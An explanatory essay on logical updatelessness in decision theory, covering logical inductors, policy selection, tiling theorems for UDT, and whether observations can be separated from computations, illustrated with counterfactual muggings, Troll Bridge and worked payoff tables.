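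*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the same idea, defines a logical inductor as a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its profits can grow without limit.

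Suppose nobody has an efficient way to guess distant digits of pi, and the market prices "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 20 cents for every large n. A trader could sell one share for each digit. It would collect 20 cents a share and pay out 10 cents on average, since about one digit in ten is a 7, so its profit would grow without limit. A logical inductor rules this out, so its prices for these statements must approach 10 cents.

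Logical induction requires only that the agent not be *easy* to exploit, which is a weaker demand than the Dutch book argument makes. Demski and colleagues point out that the usual argument assumes a bookmaker who knows exactly as much as the agent. That assumption is hard to make sense of when the agent could draw an inference but hasn't yet had time to.

It also allows many early mistakes. A trader that makes $1,000 from badly wrong prices in the first week and nothing afterwards has not exploited the market in this sense. Yet the early prices matter most for an updateless agent, since they are its prior. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged that their guarantees hold only in the long run, that the algorithm wastes resources, and that it isn't a method for making decisions. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents it as one answer to logical uncertainty.

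### Directing a successor that knows more

In his October 2017 post *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, Scott Garrabrant explained why he thought empirical updatelessness was easy and logical updatelessness hard. He treated logical updatelessness as a case of a limited agent trying to direct a more powerful one.

In the toy models where researchers can define updatelessness, the agent is logically omniscient and learns only by observing, so it is as powerful at the start as it will ever be. It chooses a policy, and its later selves follow that policy without thinking. When the agent also learns by computing, its later selves are smarter than the early self that makes the choice. The early self can't store a policy that covers every result they might reach, so it has to choose a complicated program for them to run, and it can't foresee everything the program will do.

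Reflective consistency makes this worse, because it requires a single centre of control for the agent's whole life. The centre must be simple enough for the early agent to use, yet the far more capable late agent must still optimise on the centre's behalf. If the early agent foresaw one particular mugging with a digit of pi, it could decide to pay, but it is harder to settle in general when a later self may use what it has computed and when it must ignore it.

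Updatelessness about observations is easy only in the toy model. A realistic agent that is updateless only about observations will also keep thinking, and its later selves will do things it couldn't have predicted. Still, the argument shows why the solution for coins doesn't carry over to digits.

### Forgetting the axioms

Garrabrant had earlier hoped that changing the market would be enough. In *Universal Inductors*, he defined a logical inductor that starts without axioms and never sees a theorem. Its beliefs are about an infinite string of bits, and each bit can stand for a mathematical statement. We condition on the theorems of Peano arithmetic to get beliefs about arithmetic, or on those of ZFC to get beliefs about sets. Conditioning always makes sense because a universal inductor, unlike the original kind, is a proper probability distribution at every stage. If learning mathematics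 is just conditioning, an agent might become logically updateless by using the distribution it had before conditioning, as it does with a coin flip.

Going back, however, makes the agent unsure which theory is true, when it needs to be unsure what a computation returns. Suppose the string consists of the binary digits of pi. A few lines of code can print them, and in the long run the inductor gives more weight to strings with short descriptions. A string that matches pi for a million digits and then differs needs the same code plus, typically, about 20 more bits to specify where it first differs. Each extra bit roughly halves a string's weight, so the false string gets about a millionth of the weight of the true one. After seeing enough early digits, the inductor can predict the distant ones without any axioms, so the agent has no state of ignorance about them to return to.

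*Doubts about Updatelessness*, a 2018 write-up of a discussion with Abram Demski, works out what such an agent does in a logical-coin mugging. Omega asks for $1 if a distant binary digit of pi is 0. If the digit is 1, Omega pays the agent $2, provided the agent would have paid on a 0. The agent already knows the digit when it chooses its policy. If the digit is 1, a policy of paying is worth nearly $2, so the agent adopts it and collects the money. If the digit is 0, the same policy loses about $1, so the agent refuses to pay.

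This looks like cheating, because one would expect the agent's calculation of the digit to come out differently in a world where the digit was different, but Omega would eventually have to falsify all of mathematics to make that happen. A universal inductor contains traders that compute pi in every efficient way, including encrypted methods, random sampling, methods nobody has invented yet, and programs that check themselves for tampering. To make them all agree on a false digit, Omega would have to falsify other mathematics they rely on, then whatever is connected with that, and so on.

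Omega could instead alter only the calculations it recognises, but then the result depends on how the agent does its arithmetic. Suppose the real digit is 1. If an inductor computes pi in obscure ways that Omega misses, its altered copy still believes the digit is 1 and sticks to a policy of paying, so Omega rewards the real inductor. If another inductor computes pi in ways Omega recognises, its altered copy believes the digit is 0 and refuses to pay, so Omega gives the real inductor nothing. An Omega like this breaks the fairness assumption behind the first tiling theorem, because it rewards agents for how they think. That is a good reason to discount muggings that depend on surgery, but not the card game with a pseudorandom deck.

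The same post gives an example of how much knowledge an agent should set aside. Before a mugging with the same stakes, the agent can look at a hint, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the final bit 75% of the time. If it doesn't look, paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. If it looks and pays only after a hint of 1, it gets 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1), or about $0.63. Looking is better as long as Omega keeps the hint fixed when it considers the other value of the bit.

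In general, the agent should update on everything the predictor holds fixed and choose a policy for the rest. Demski and his co-authors reached the same rule years later with their demonstration flips. The proof uses ordinary probabilities, so it doesn't strictly cover logical inductors. If the rule does carry over, then, as the post concludes, logical updatelessness has more to do with influencing the predictor's computation than with caring about mathematically impossible worlds.

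### Stopping the inductor early

Demski wondered whether a good theory of logical counterfactuals would also produce logical updatelessness. In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, he described a somewhat plausible substitute, in which the agent relies on a hypothetical set of axioms to work out how another strategy would have done. This helps little while the problem of logical counterfactuals remains unsolved.

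His *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* takes a cruder route:

1. Run a logical inductor until an early day, f(n).
2. Use that day's prices to choose a policy, which here is a program that takes the inductor's later prices and returns an action.
3. Let the inductor run on until day n.
4. Give the day-n prices to the policy and do what it returns.

The early beliefs decide how the agent will use the later ones. Now and then the agent picks a policy pseudorandomly instead, so that it learns what different policies lead to. As n grows, it settles on these choices:

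| Problem | What the agent must not know on day f(n) | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Five-and-ten | Nothing in particular | Takes the $10 |
| Logical-coin mugging | The digit | Pays |
| Agent Simulates Predictor | The prediction | Takes one box |
| Blackmail letter | Whether the letter will come | Refuses |
| Planting flowers | Whether it exists | Plants them |
| Troll Bridge | No choice of f helps | Won't cross a safe bridge |

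In Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor can run the inductor past day f(n) but not as far as day n. It can therefore work out which policy the agent chose, even though the agent will later be able to work out the prediction. On day f(n), the agent sees that the predictor will fill the box if the agent's policy is to take one box, so it chooses that policy.

The blackmailer knows whether a rare disaster is coming and sends a letter asking for money if either the disaster will happen or the agent will pay, but not both. Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance and the letter asks for $1,000. An agent with a policy of paying gets the letter in the 99% of cases without a disaster, so the policy costs $990 on average. An agent that chooses before it knows about the letter can see this cost and can see that paying does nothing to prevent the disaster.

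In the flower problem, a designer inspects the agent's code and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but would rather plant them than never exist. Policy selection works here only if neither the agent's axioms nor its senses reveal before day f(n) that it exists.

In the logical-coin mugging, the agent pays only if the digit is too hard for the inductor to compute by day f(n). If f grows more slowly, the agent pays for easier digits too, but it chooses its policy using cruder beliefs and takes longer to settle on sensible policies. For the 100-digit number that might be prime, choosing f amounts to choosing a row of the table in the previous section. Demski accepts the trade-off, since an agent that pays for easier digits has to take crazier possibilities seriously. But it bothers him that the method gives no guidance on how to choose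 f, and he calls it "just a dirty trick".

A reader suggested adding a stage, in which a still earlier state of the inductor decides how to use the early one. A later commenter answered that extra stages better protect the agent from learning too much, but also give its silliest beliefs more control over what it does. The commenter considered the problem unsolvable in general. The agent's early beliefs are chaotic because it has updated on too little, but updating on too much makes its later beliefs harmful. To know when to stop updating, it must either have already thought for a long time or have started with a lucky prior. This seems right for a rule meant to work in every possible environment, though, as the commenter allowed, some stopping times may still work well in the environments an agent is likely to meet.

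Another reader asked why the agent couldn't watch for muggings from the start and commit as soon as it found one. The reply was that the inductor's first beliefs aren't good enough to recognise a mugging.

Troll Bridge defeats the method whatever f is, so long as f keeps growing. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as a random experiment. Crossing on purpose is safe. The argument, which Demski credits mainly to a colleague named Sam, uses Löb's theorem again:

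1. Suppose the agent has a proof that crossing leads to an explosion.
2. The inductor takes account of proofs, so crossing looks bad and the agent crosses only as an experiment.
3. The troll then blows up the bridge. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, it does lead to one.
4. The agent can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing leads to an explosion.

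From then on the agent avoids the bridge, even if its early beliefs favoured crossing. Demski had not checked the proof in detail. One commenter doubted that the proof would hold if a trader with 90% of the market's money strongly favoured crossing, and the reply was that such a trader would go broke as soon as the theorem appeared.

Policy selection also lacks the kind of reflective consistency that Garrabrant's argument requires. Once the agent has chosen a policy, it can't change its choice, and that policy may or may not be able to copy better ones. Demski wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without wanting to replace itself, and he thought policy selection was unlikely to produce one.

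### When the observation is a whole state of mind

In 2023 Martín Soto and Demski developed an updateless theory that uses a logical inductor and imposes further conditions on its beliefs. They left open the choice of what to update on. Two years later, Demski and colleagues wrote that the resulting version of updateless decision theory was not very good and had not led to a tiling theorem. They traced the difficulty to two features of logical inductors.

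One problem is that the prior is terrible. The inductor hasn't had time to make its early beliefs coherent, so they can be almost anything, and there is little reason to keep commitments based on them. Demski and colleagues would like the agent to treat a bad mathematical prior as it treats the demonstration flips, acting as if it had updated unless it has a good reason not to. With coins, we can show when this happens by splitting expected utility into one term for each possible observation. To do the same for mathematics, we need to know what counts as a mathematical observation.

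The other difficulty is that when an agent thinks for longer, many of its beliefs shift at once, and the shifts depend on which inferences it had time to make as well as on what it was told. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's entire belief state as the observation. A policy then maps each possible belief state to an action, and the agent has to weigh each belief state by its probability.

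A statement that lists all of an inductor's current prices is too long for the inductor to have priced. Suppose an inductor has prices for 1,000 statements today, none of them longer than 200 symbols. A statement that gives all 1,000 prices to three decimal places contains at least 3,000 digits, so the inductor has no price for it. Tomorrow the inductor will price longer statements, but it will also have more prices to list, so the full list will still be too long.

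Sam Eisenstat proposed a partial repair in unpublished work, which Demski and colleagues describe in an appendix. Bayesian Logical Induction separates "small" statements, which the inductor really prices, from "large" ones, which it doesn't yet. We can set the prices of large statements however we like without making the market exploitable, so Eisenstat sets them to make every change of belief look like a Bayesian update. Two rules do most of the work:

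- Given that tomorrow's price list will be Q, the agent's probability for a statement is the price that Q assigns to it.
- Today's price for a statement is the average of its prices on tomorrow's possible lists, weighted by how likely each list is.

Suppose a statement costs 50 cents today, and it costs 80 cents on one of tomorrow's possible lists and 40 cents on the other. The first list must then have a probability of 1/4 and the second 3/4, because 1/4 × 80 + 3/4 × 40 = 50. When the agent learns which list is the real one, the price moves exactly as if it had conditioned on an observation. (The construction rounds prices so that there are only finitely many lists, and the rounding becomes finer as time passes.)

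However, an agent can satisfy both rules by being certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's. Its average forecast is then what the rules require, but it assigns probability zero to any change in prices. The agent's small beliefs probably don't share this certainty, so its large and small beliefs conflict. Demski and colleagues conclude that the proposal is incomplete.

The agent must also judge what would follow if it responded to a particular belief state in a particular way, which is another large statement. Demski and colleagues suggest two conditions that might extend its beliefs about small statements to large ones like this. The first is that the expected value of A + B should equal the expected value of A plus the expected value of B. The second, which was Soto's idea, is that an agent that believes a general rule should believe every instance of it to the same extent, however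 long the instance is. They conjecture that conditions like these would allow a version of UDT 1.0 for an agent with logical uncertainty, but they have no proof.

*Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs*, part of a forum series on updateless decision theory, deals with the size problem differently, by replacing the early agent's list of prices with a procedure that later selves can consult about any statement. An ordinary logical inductor can't price one statement at a time. Its traders can use the price of any statement when they bet on another, so it has to compute all the prices together.

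The proposal groups statements by length. A trader betting on statements of a given length may look only at prices for statements of that length or shorter, from that day or earlier. It can either use its leftover money to bet on longer statements or save it for statements of the same length the next day. Each price then depends on finitely many others, and no trader can bet money it doesn't have.

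If the early self is allowed to think before it answers, it might compute the digit. The proposal therefore lets its thinking time grow only in proportion to the length of the question. It gets about 12 units of time for the trillionth digit of pi and about 15 for the quadrillionth, far too few to compute either, so the agent still pays. If Omega makes the money depend on whether 206,892,346 is even, the agent can tell from the last digit, so it refuses to pay.

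This approach sets a boundary that policy selection leaves to the designer, but the boundary depends on how the problem is worded. If Omega referred to the billionth digit by saying "one plus one plus one" for several months, the agent would have time to compute the digit and keep its money. An attempt to make the full decision theory behave sensibly has so far failed because of further technical obstacles.

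### Trusting a choice before knowing it

Demski and colleagues made more progress with UDT 1.0, which chooses its response to each observation when the observation arrives. Their first theorem assumes that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good when considered individually. The two-button problem violates this assumption, because pressing green twice is better overall, but pressing green once looks worse to an agent that expects to press red the other time. They were dissatisfied with the theorem because it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

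In their next theorem, the agent reasons about how it decides. A self-modifying action can overwrite only one entry of the policy, and that entry can't be a further self-modification. For example, the agent could rewire itself today so that it will pay Omega tomorrow.

1. By an assumption called Fine-Grained Fairness, rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire and then paying anyway.
2. This can't be worth more than the best combination of an ordinary action today and a response tomorrow.
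3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects at least as much from "whatever response the search for the best combination picks" as from the best combination itself.
4. By Action Coordination, the agent is certain that this search picks the same response as UDT 1.0 will pick tomorrow.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0. Supposing that it will do so adds nothing to its beliefs, so the value in step 3 is just that of its best ordinary action today.

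Rewiring is therefore never strictly better than the best ordinary action. This theorem, unlike the one for UDT 1.1, satisfies the Vingean Principle, because the agent doesn't have to know what it will do tomorrow.

But the agent nearly has to know how well it will do. Suppose that, given its best action today, it values one response tomorrow at $60 and the other at $40, but hasn't worked out which the search will pick. If it thinks each is equally likely, and learns nothing about their value from the search's choice, it expects $50 from "whatever the search picks". Step 3 requires it to expect at least $60. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They also note that the agent must assign probabilities to claims about its own probabilities, and that the best framework they cite for this isn't computationally feasible.

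This theorem doesn't require the agent to be updateless about mathematics, and the agent's observations can be ordinary ones, such as the result of a coin flip. But both weaknesses come from logical uncertainty. An agent that is updateless only about observations still needs to trust calculations it hasn't done yet, so a realistic tiling theorem for the empirical half needs some of the same theory.

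*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken the assumption in step 3. The note has no named author, affiliation or date, but it cites a manuscript from September 2025, so it must be later. Its first result is that if the agent undervalues "whatever the search picks" by at most ε, modifying itself can look at most ε better than the best ordinary action. The bound stays at ε because the error enters the proof once and no later step magnifies it. In the example, the shortfall is $10, so rewiring can look at most $10 better.

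The note then has the agent face the same decision many times. It uses a 2023 design by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, in which the agent tests hypotheses that each recommend an action and predict its payoff. Under the note's conditions, the average error per round tends to zero, but large errors can still continue forever. For example, an agent that made a $10 error in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would have an average error of 10 cents after 1,000 rounds and a fiftieth of a cent after a million. If self-modification is irreversible, the agent may be unable to undo even one such error.

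Other steps of the proof also assume that the agent knows the results of its own calculations. The note reduces these assumptions to one condition on the inductor, which must have well-calibrated beliefs about the comparisons that matter to the decision and must learn the average payoffs correctly. This still leaves an assumption that the agent's response to one observation carries no information about its response to another. The note offers two ways to do without it:

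- The agent can check whether its usual action is the best partner for every response to the other observation. If so, it has no lasting reason to modify itself, but it may be stuck with a policy that isn't the best overall.
- The agent can commit to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, but less and less frequently. It then approaches the best payoff, but this is no use to an agent that decides only once.

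The second way also requires each combination to have a constant average payoff. This condition fails if Omega knows the agent's habits but can't foresee its trembles, because the apparent value of refusing then depends on those habits.

The abstract's claim that the result removes omniscience is too strong. The proofs rely on Bayesian Logical Induction, which Demski and colleagues consider incomplete, and on the extra coherence conditions that they only conjectured would be enough. The proofs also keep the limit of one overwritten entry per self-modification. Most importantly for logical updatelessness, the note compares modifying with not modifying at a single round's prices. Its theorem therefore doesn't cover the logical-coin mugging, where an early self that gives the digit even odds conflicts with a later self that has computed it.

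## Whether observations can be told apart from computations

An agent that is updateless about observations alone needs a rule for deciding which things it learns are observations. The simplest rule came up in a 2024 forum discussion of a post by Martín Soto. The designer gives the agent a prior over universes and an observation channel, such as a camera or a keyboard. Whatever comes in through the channel is an observation, and whatever the agent works out internally is a computation. The agent can then keep its prior when something arrives through the channel and change its beliefs when it calculates.

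Another participant proposed testing instead whether unlimited computing power would remove the uncertainty. Before a coin lands, several self-consistent worlds remain possible however long the agent thinks, so the agent learns something new by looking at the coin. Whether a distant digit of pi is even has just one consistent answer, and the agent is unsure of it only because its computing power is limited.

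Neither test is meant for doubts about which axioms of mathematics to accept. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* uses "logical updatelessness" to mean updatelessness about computations and calls updatelessness about the choice of logical system mostly a distraction.

### One digit learned in three ways

The channel rule classifies ways of learning and the computing-power test classifies facts, so they can give different results when the same fact can be learned in different ways. In Nesov's example, the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8. An agent might work this out for itself, read "even" off a calculator that is right 99% of the time, or hear it from Omega, who is always honest.

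| How the agent learns that the digit is even | By the channel rule | What unlimited computing power would leave uncertain beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Works it out | Computation | Nothing |
| Reads it off a calculator | Observation | Whether the calculator will make an error |
| Hears it from Omega | Observation | Nothing, if Omega was sure to announce this digit's parity |

The disagreement affects what the agent does in the mugging when it can't compute the digit and has only Omega's word. Under the channel rule, the agent doesn't update on the announcement, so it still gives each parity a probability of one half and pays, because the policy of paying is worth $4,950. Under the computing-power test, the digit is a mathematical fact, so an agent that is updateless only about empirical facts should believe Omega and refuse. If the agent computes the digit itself, it refuses under either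 rule.

The channel rule also depends on where the agent ends and the world begins. If an engineer moved the calculator's chip into the agent, the same circuit would do the same sum, but its result would now count as a computation. Memory causes a similar problem. In the formalism of Demski and colleagues, whatever the agent remembers is part of its observation. If the agent computes the digit on Monday and reads the saved answer on Tuesday, the answer counts as an observation on Tuesday. An agent with no time to repeat the calculation on Tuesday would refuse to pay Omega on Monday but pay on Tuesday.

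In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov doubts that there is a firm boundary between observations and computations. He describes observation as more like a merger, in which the data become part of the agent.

The rule works better for messages that combine the two kinds of information. Suppose Omega hands the agent an encrypted note saying how a coin fell, and the agent breaks the code by calculation. The agent can be certain that the string decodes to "tails", since that is a mathematical fact. But receiving this string instead of another is an observation, so the agent doesn't update on it. It still assigns tails a probability of one half and pays, just as it would if the note had been in plain English.

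### Quine's objection

Soto's main philosophical objection to the line between observations and computations comes from W. V. O. Quine. Philosophers traditionally divided truths into analytic ones, which hold because of what words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic ones, which depend on how the world is. In 1951 Quine argued that nobody had explained this difference without circularity. He held that our beliefs form a web, which we test against experience as a whole, and that we could give up any belief, even a law of logic, if the rest of the web gave us enough reason to. If he is right, there is no sharp distinction between purely computational and purely empirical information.

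The defender of the channel rule replied that an engineer could still build the agent. The agent's prior, channel and internal calculations are all parts of its design, so the designer can tell which part a piece of information came from without a theory of meaning.

The reply works because Quine's argument is about the status of statements, and the channel rule classifies information by how it arrives. Soto wasn't sure that the philosophical problem had practical consequences, and he assumed for the sake of argument that all sufficiently advanced agents would classify information the same way. His opponent didn't see why they would need to, since agents that classified it differently could discuss the edge cases. The computing-power test is more vulnerable to Quine's argument because it does sort statements.

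### Coins that an agent could compute

The coin in Nesov's original mugging is deterministic. Given the laws of physics and the exact state of the world before the toss, "tails" follows by calculation, much as the digit follows from the definition of pi. A strong enough reasoner with that information could therefore compute the outcome of the toss, which is the standard example of an empirical fact.

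The usual answer is that the agent doesn't know the exact starting state. If its prior covers many starting states, half of which lead to heads, its probability of heads stays at one half however long it thinks. The coin then counts as empirical only because the prior covers many starting states. In one forum exchange, a participant imagined an agent that cares about a single world program, in which Omega is hard-coded to use the millionth digit of pi as its coin. All of this agent's uncertainty about the coin is logical. The same would be true of an ordinary coin if the agent's prior contained only one set of laws and one starting state.

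Whether something can serve as a coin also depends on how much the agent can compute. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* points out that a causal agent would never have bound itself to pay over a "coin" as simple as 1 ≠ 1, because it would already have worked out the answer. The same is true of a physical coin if the agent can simulate the toss before hearing of the game.

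### Turning the digit into a coin

The conversion also works in the other direction. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* suggests treating the position of the digit as a random variable. Suppose Omega draws a position at random from a range in which half the digits are even, and the agent has already computed every digit in the range but can't know in advance which position Omega will name. The agent learns the position through the channel, so an agent that is updateless about observations doesn't update on it, and the policy "pay whenever Omega names an even digit" is worth $4,950. If the digit drawn is odd, Omega only has to ask what the agent would do on hearing a position such as 10,000, without supposing that the 10,000th digit is odd.

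The agent therefore pays here but refuses when the position was fixed from the start, even though Omega may say the same words in both cases. Using a coin to decide whether Omega will reward odd or even digits has the same effect.

One commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* wanted to treat every logical-coin mugging this way, by modelling how Omega chose its statement. The agent would use its real ignorance about Omega's starting conditions, after setting aside its knowledge that they led to this particular question. The commenter didn't know how to set that knowledge aside, or whether the answer would change if the agent started from earlier and earlier conditions, perhaps as far back as the beginning of the universe.

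Some cases involve no randomness. In another exchange, someone proposed an Omega that rewards the agent if the 10¹⁰th digit of pi is 0, 2 or 5. It picks these numbers because people have ten fingers, and it rewards instead of punishing because "e" is the fifth letter of the alphabet. The reply was that an agent that could verify the reason for the numbers should assign the event a probability of 0.3, even if the position were only 10. That seems sensible, but Omega's procedure and the digit are both fixed, so the 0.3 is still a probability for a mathematical fact.

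### Uncertainty about one's own code

A different conversion applies when Omega edits the agent's program, as Nesov's version requires. The agent then can't tell whether it is the original or the altered copy. This is an empirical question, because the agent could have been running a different program. Dai's theory assumed that an agent knows its own source code with certainty. A comment under Nesov's post suggests that an agent following a version without this assumption would pay, though the details of that version remained to be worked out.

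Nesov's answer is to drop the distinction between logical uncertainty and uncertainty about the output of one's own program. An agent can have its full source code and still not know what the code will do, because even a simple calculation takes some steps. The conversion also works only when the predictor alters the agent, so it doesn't cover a case where Omega just runs the original program on a false report.

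A more ambitious proposal uses an agent's uncertainty about its own code to avoid logical counterfactuals altogether. The agent is updateful about logic and updateless about observations. When it considers an action that its actual program wouldn't take, it supposes that its programmers wrote a different program. This supposition implies nothing mathematically false, because the programmers could have done so.

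But a world with different programmers may differ in other ways too. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between left, which always pays $10, and right, which always pays $5. To evaluate going right, it imagines a version of itself with an exception in its code, such as "go right if you have done so less than a tenth of the time". If one in ten of the worlds that produce such exceptions is unusually rich, the agent may find an exception whose world looks very attractive. It then goes right to be the agent in that world, and never learns to go left more than about 90% of the time. The critic who raised this admitted being imprecise about how the agent might reason. The proposal's defender thought it even stranger to imagine an unchanged optimiser picking the worse option, but later concluded that the proposal worked less well than it had seemed.

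### A calculator that counts twice

Updating on a calculator's display can lead to bad bets. Suppose an agent gives a mathematical statement X a probability of 50%, and a calculator that is right 99% of the time reports that X is true. The agent can bet on X, winning $1 if it is true and losing $1,000 if it is false. At 99% confidence, the bet has an expected loss of about $9.

Now suppose the agent reasons evidentially, lives in a universe with N copies of itself in the same situation, and cares about their total winnings. Each copy has its own calculator, and the errors are random. The agent assumes every copy that saw "true" will choose as it does.

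1. It updates on the display and gives X a probability of 99%.
2. If X is true, 0.99N copies saw "true", so betting wins $0.99N in total.
3. If X is false, 0.01N copies saw "true", so betting loses $10N.
4. The bet appears to be worth 0.99 × $0.99N − 0.01 × $10N, or about $0.88N, so the agent accepts.

The agent has used the calculator's reliability twice, once to raise the probability of X and again to count the copies. It would therefore accept odds of up to 99 × 99 to 1, as if it were 99.99% confident. If it keeps its prior instead, the bet is worth 0.5 × $0.99N − 0.5 × $10N, a loss of about $4.51N, and the agent accepts odds only up to 99 to 1. This kind of agent should let its policy depend on the display without updating its prior on it, even though the display reports a mathematical fact.

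The agent can also avoid the mistake by counting the copies that saw "false". If it assumes that they will bet against X whenever it bets on X, then N copies bet regardless of whether X is true, and updating gives the right odds.

A similar mistake can occur with proofs, which undercuts this apparent reason to separate calculators from calculations. Let X now be the claim that two independent statements are both true, each with a prior probability of one half. Half of the copies try to prove one statement and half the other, and each copy succeeds if its statement is true. An agent that has proved its statement gives X a probability of 50%. If X is true, all N copies have found a proof and will bet; if X is false, only half of them will. The stakes therefore seem twice as high when X is true, and the agent is willing to risk $2 to win $1.

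Under the prior, this bet wins $N with probability 1/4 and loses $N with probability 1/2, for an average loss of $0.25N. The agent learned nothing about either statement through its channel, so the channel rule doesn't prevent the loss.

The example requires the agent to see its choice as linked to those of copies that proved something else. If it counts only copies that proved the same statement, it bets at the correct even odds. One commenter replaced the two statements with facts about the universe, such as the value of the Hubble constant, and the proofs with experiments, and found that the same argument held. In both versions, the agent's bet depends on which copies it regards as choosing with it. The person who proposed the proof example still considered it weaker than the calculator case, partly because such situations are rarer.

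### Positions between the two halves

Soto has described a lattice of partial updatelessness, in which an agent can choose separately for each piece of information whether to update on it. Each commitment is a set of things the agent won't update on, ranging from the empty set (complete updatefulness) to the set of everything (complete updatelessness). One commitment is more updateful than another if its set is contained in the other's. Many pairs can't be ranked. For example, an agent that ignores only its calculator is neither more nor less updateful than one that ignores only Omega.

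With three pieces of information there are eight commitments. Suppose an agent has worked out that the digit is even, seen "even" on the calculator, and heard the same from Omega. Suppose also that Omega keeps the calculator's display fixed when it considers what the agent would have done. Five of the eight commitments are enough to show the pattern:

| What the agent won't update on | Chance it gives to an odd digit | Worth of paying |
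|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −$100 |
| The calculator and Omega | 0 | −$100 |
| Its own calculation | 0 | −$100 |
| Its own calculation and Omega | 1% | $1 |
| All three | 50% | $4,950 |

The second row shows an agent that is updateless about observations alone. The third shows the reverse, an agent that ignores its own arithmetic but believes what others tell it. The three commitments left out of the table also lead to refusal. Ignoring one source of a fact changes nothing if the agent can learn the same fact from another. Soto acknowledges this complication when he notes that pieces of information may not be independent.

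Soto counts an agent as updating on something whenever the agent's decisions depend on it. A reader asked whether a completely updateless agent would then always take the same action. It would if "decision" means a single act. Dai's agent does respond to what it sees, so the lattice can describe it only if "decision" means its choice of policy.

A real agent could learn indefinitely many things and couldn't list them all, so its commitment has to be a program that decides what to let through. The channel rule is one short program of this kind. Others could let a fact through with some probability, or only if at least three of five related facts are true. A filter could even run a copy of the agent's own reasoning on each item, which would allow subtler distinctions. But the copy would have learned the item before deciding whether the agent should, so its decision could depend on what the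 agent had meant to ignore.

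## An agent that updates on computations but not on observations

The simplest way to use the channel rule is to build an agent that believes whatever it computes and keeps its prior about whatever arrives through the channel. Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, defended this approach in a comment on Soto's February 2024 post. Gillen was somewhat drawn to treating mathematical and empirical uncertainty alike, but the mess of logical updatelessness horrified him so much that updating fully on logic looked good by comparison.

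### Five cases

The table compares an agent that updates on computations but not on observations with an updateful agent and a fully updateless one. All three treat their own choices as evidence about copies and predictors, and begin with even odds on the coin or digit. By the time they choose, they have computed whatever they can. The twins face the same payoffs as in Soares and Fallenstein's version.

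| Case | Updateful | Observation-only | Fully updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging with a coin | Refuses, $0 | Pays, $4,950 | Pays, $4,950 |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Cooperates, 2 | Cooperates, 2 | Cooperates, 2 |
| Mugging with a digit of pi | Refuses, $0 | Refuses, $0 | Pays, $4,950 |
| Agent Simulates Predictor | Takes both boxes, $1,000 | Takes both boxes, $1,000 | Takes one box, $1,000,000 |
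| $100 bet at even odds on a digit it can compute | Wins $100 | Wins $100 | Wins $100 |

The figures for the two muggings are averages weighted by the prior. The fully updateless agent wins the bet because it chooses a program to run instead of an answer, as the 2013 workshop suggested.

The observation-only agent does better than the updateful one only in the first row, so its appeal depends on how often it meets cases like that. Alice's threat against Bob the thief and Parfit's hitchhiker are both such cases, and they are less exotic than the mugging. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver rescues the observation-only agent and leaves the updateful one in the desert. Gillen had this sort of problem in mind when he argued that the agent cooperates in the Newcomb-like situations common in the real world.

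The twins' cooperation is less secure than the second row suggests, because it depends on neither of them working out the other's move. If one twin is faster and can simulate the other, it treats the slower twin's move as settled and defects, since defecting gets it 1 more either way. The slower twin can foresee this, so it defects too, and each gets 1, as in the fourth row.

### Can thinking hurt it?

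Gillen's first argument, that the observation-only agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, is wrong as a general claim. The agent's one clear advantage here is that it never sticks to a policy because of a mathematical belief it has since corrected. This matters a lot because a logical inductor's early prices can be very inaccurate.

Suppose Omega asks for $100 because a certain digit is even, and the agent hasn't computed that digit yet. Under the channel rule, the agent still values paying at $4,950. Checking the digit first is worth $0, because the agent knows it would refuse to pay if it found an even digit, and Omega knows this too. So the agent would rather pay without checking. The "refuses" in the third row applies only if the agent already knows the digit or can't stop itself from working it out.

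The agent can also have a reason to avoid computing the digit in advance. Suppose it has time to compute the digit tonight but not tomorrow, when it will face either the mugging, with probability m, or the $100 bet. If it computes the digit, it will win the bet but refuse to pay Omega, for an expected value of $100 × (1 − m). If it doesn't, it will pay Omega but can only guess on the bet, for an expected value of $4,950 × m. Not computing the digit is better when m is above about 2%.

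| Chance of the mugging | Observation-only, computes tonight | Observation-only, stays ignorant | Fully updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $99 | $49.50 | $148.50 |
| 10% | $90 | $495 | $585 |

The fully updateless agent computes the digit, uses it for the bet, and pays Omega anyway. So in this example, only the agent that updates on computations has a reason to avoid arithmetic.

### Learning against strategic advantage

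Soto considers this conflict fundamental. Learning a digit of pi may help an agent understand mathematics or win bets, and theorems in decision theory show that information is useful in many circumstances. But an agent that lets its choices depend on the digit can no longer coordinate with the self it would have been if the digit had been odd. The agent faces the same choice about every other mathematical fact, from the tenth digit of pi to Fermat's Last Theorem.

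Soto argues that the agent can't escape the problem by learning everything first and then deciding what to use, because the same problem arises for that decision. If the decision depends on the information, the agent has already lost the strategic advantage. If it doesn't, the agent was being updateless about the information.

Yudkowsky objected in the comments to describing updatelessness as a refusal to learn. For an updateless agent, he wrote, learning just means reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted in that branch. Information can't harm such an agent unless somebody specifically punishes it for knowing something. The last column of the table above illustrates his point.

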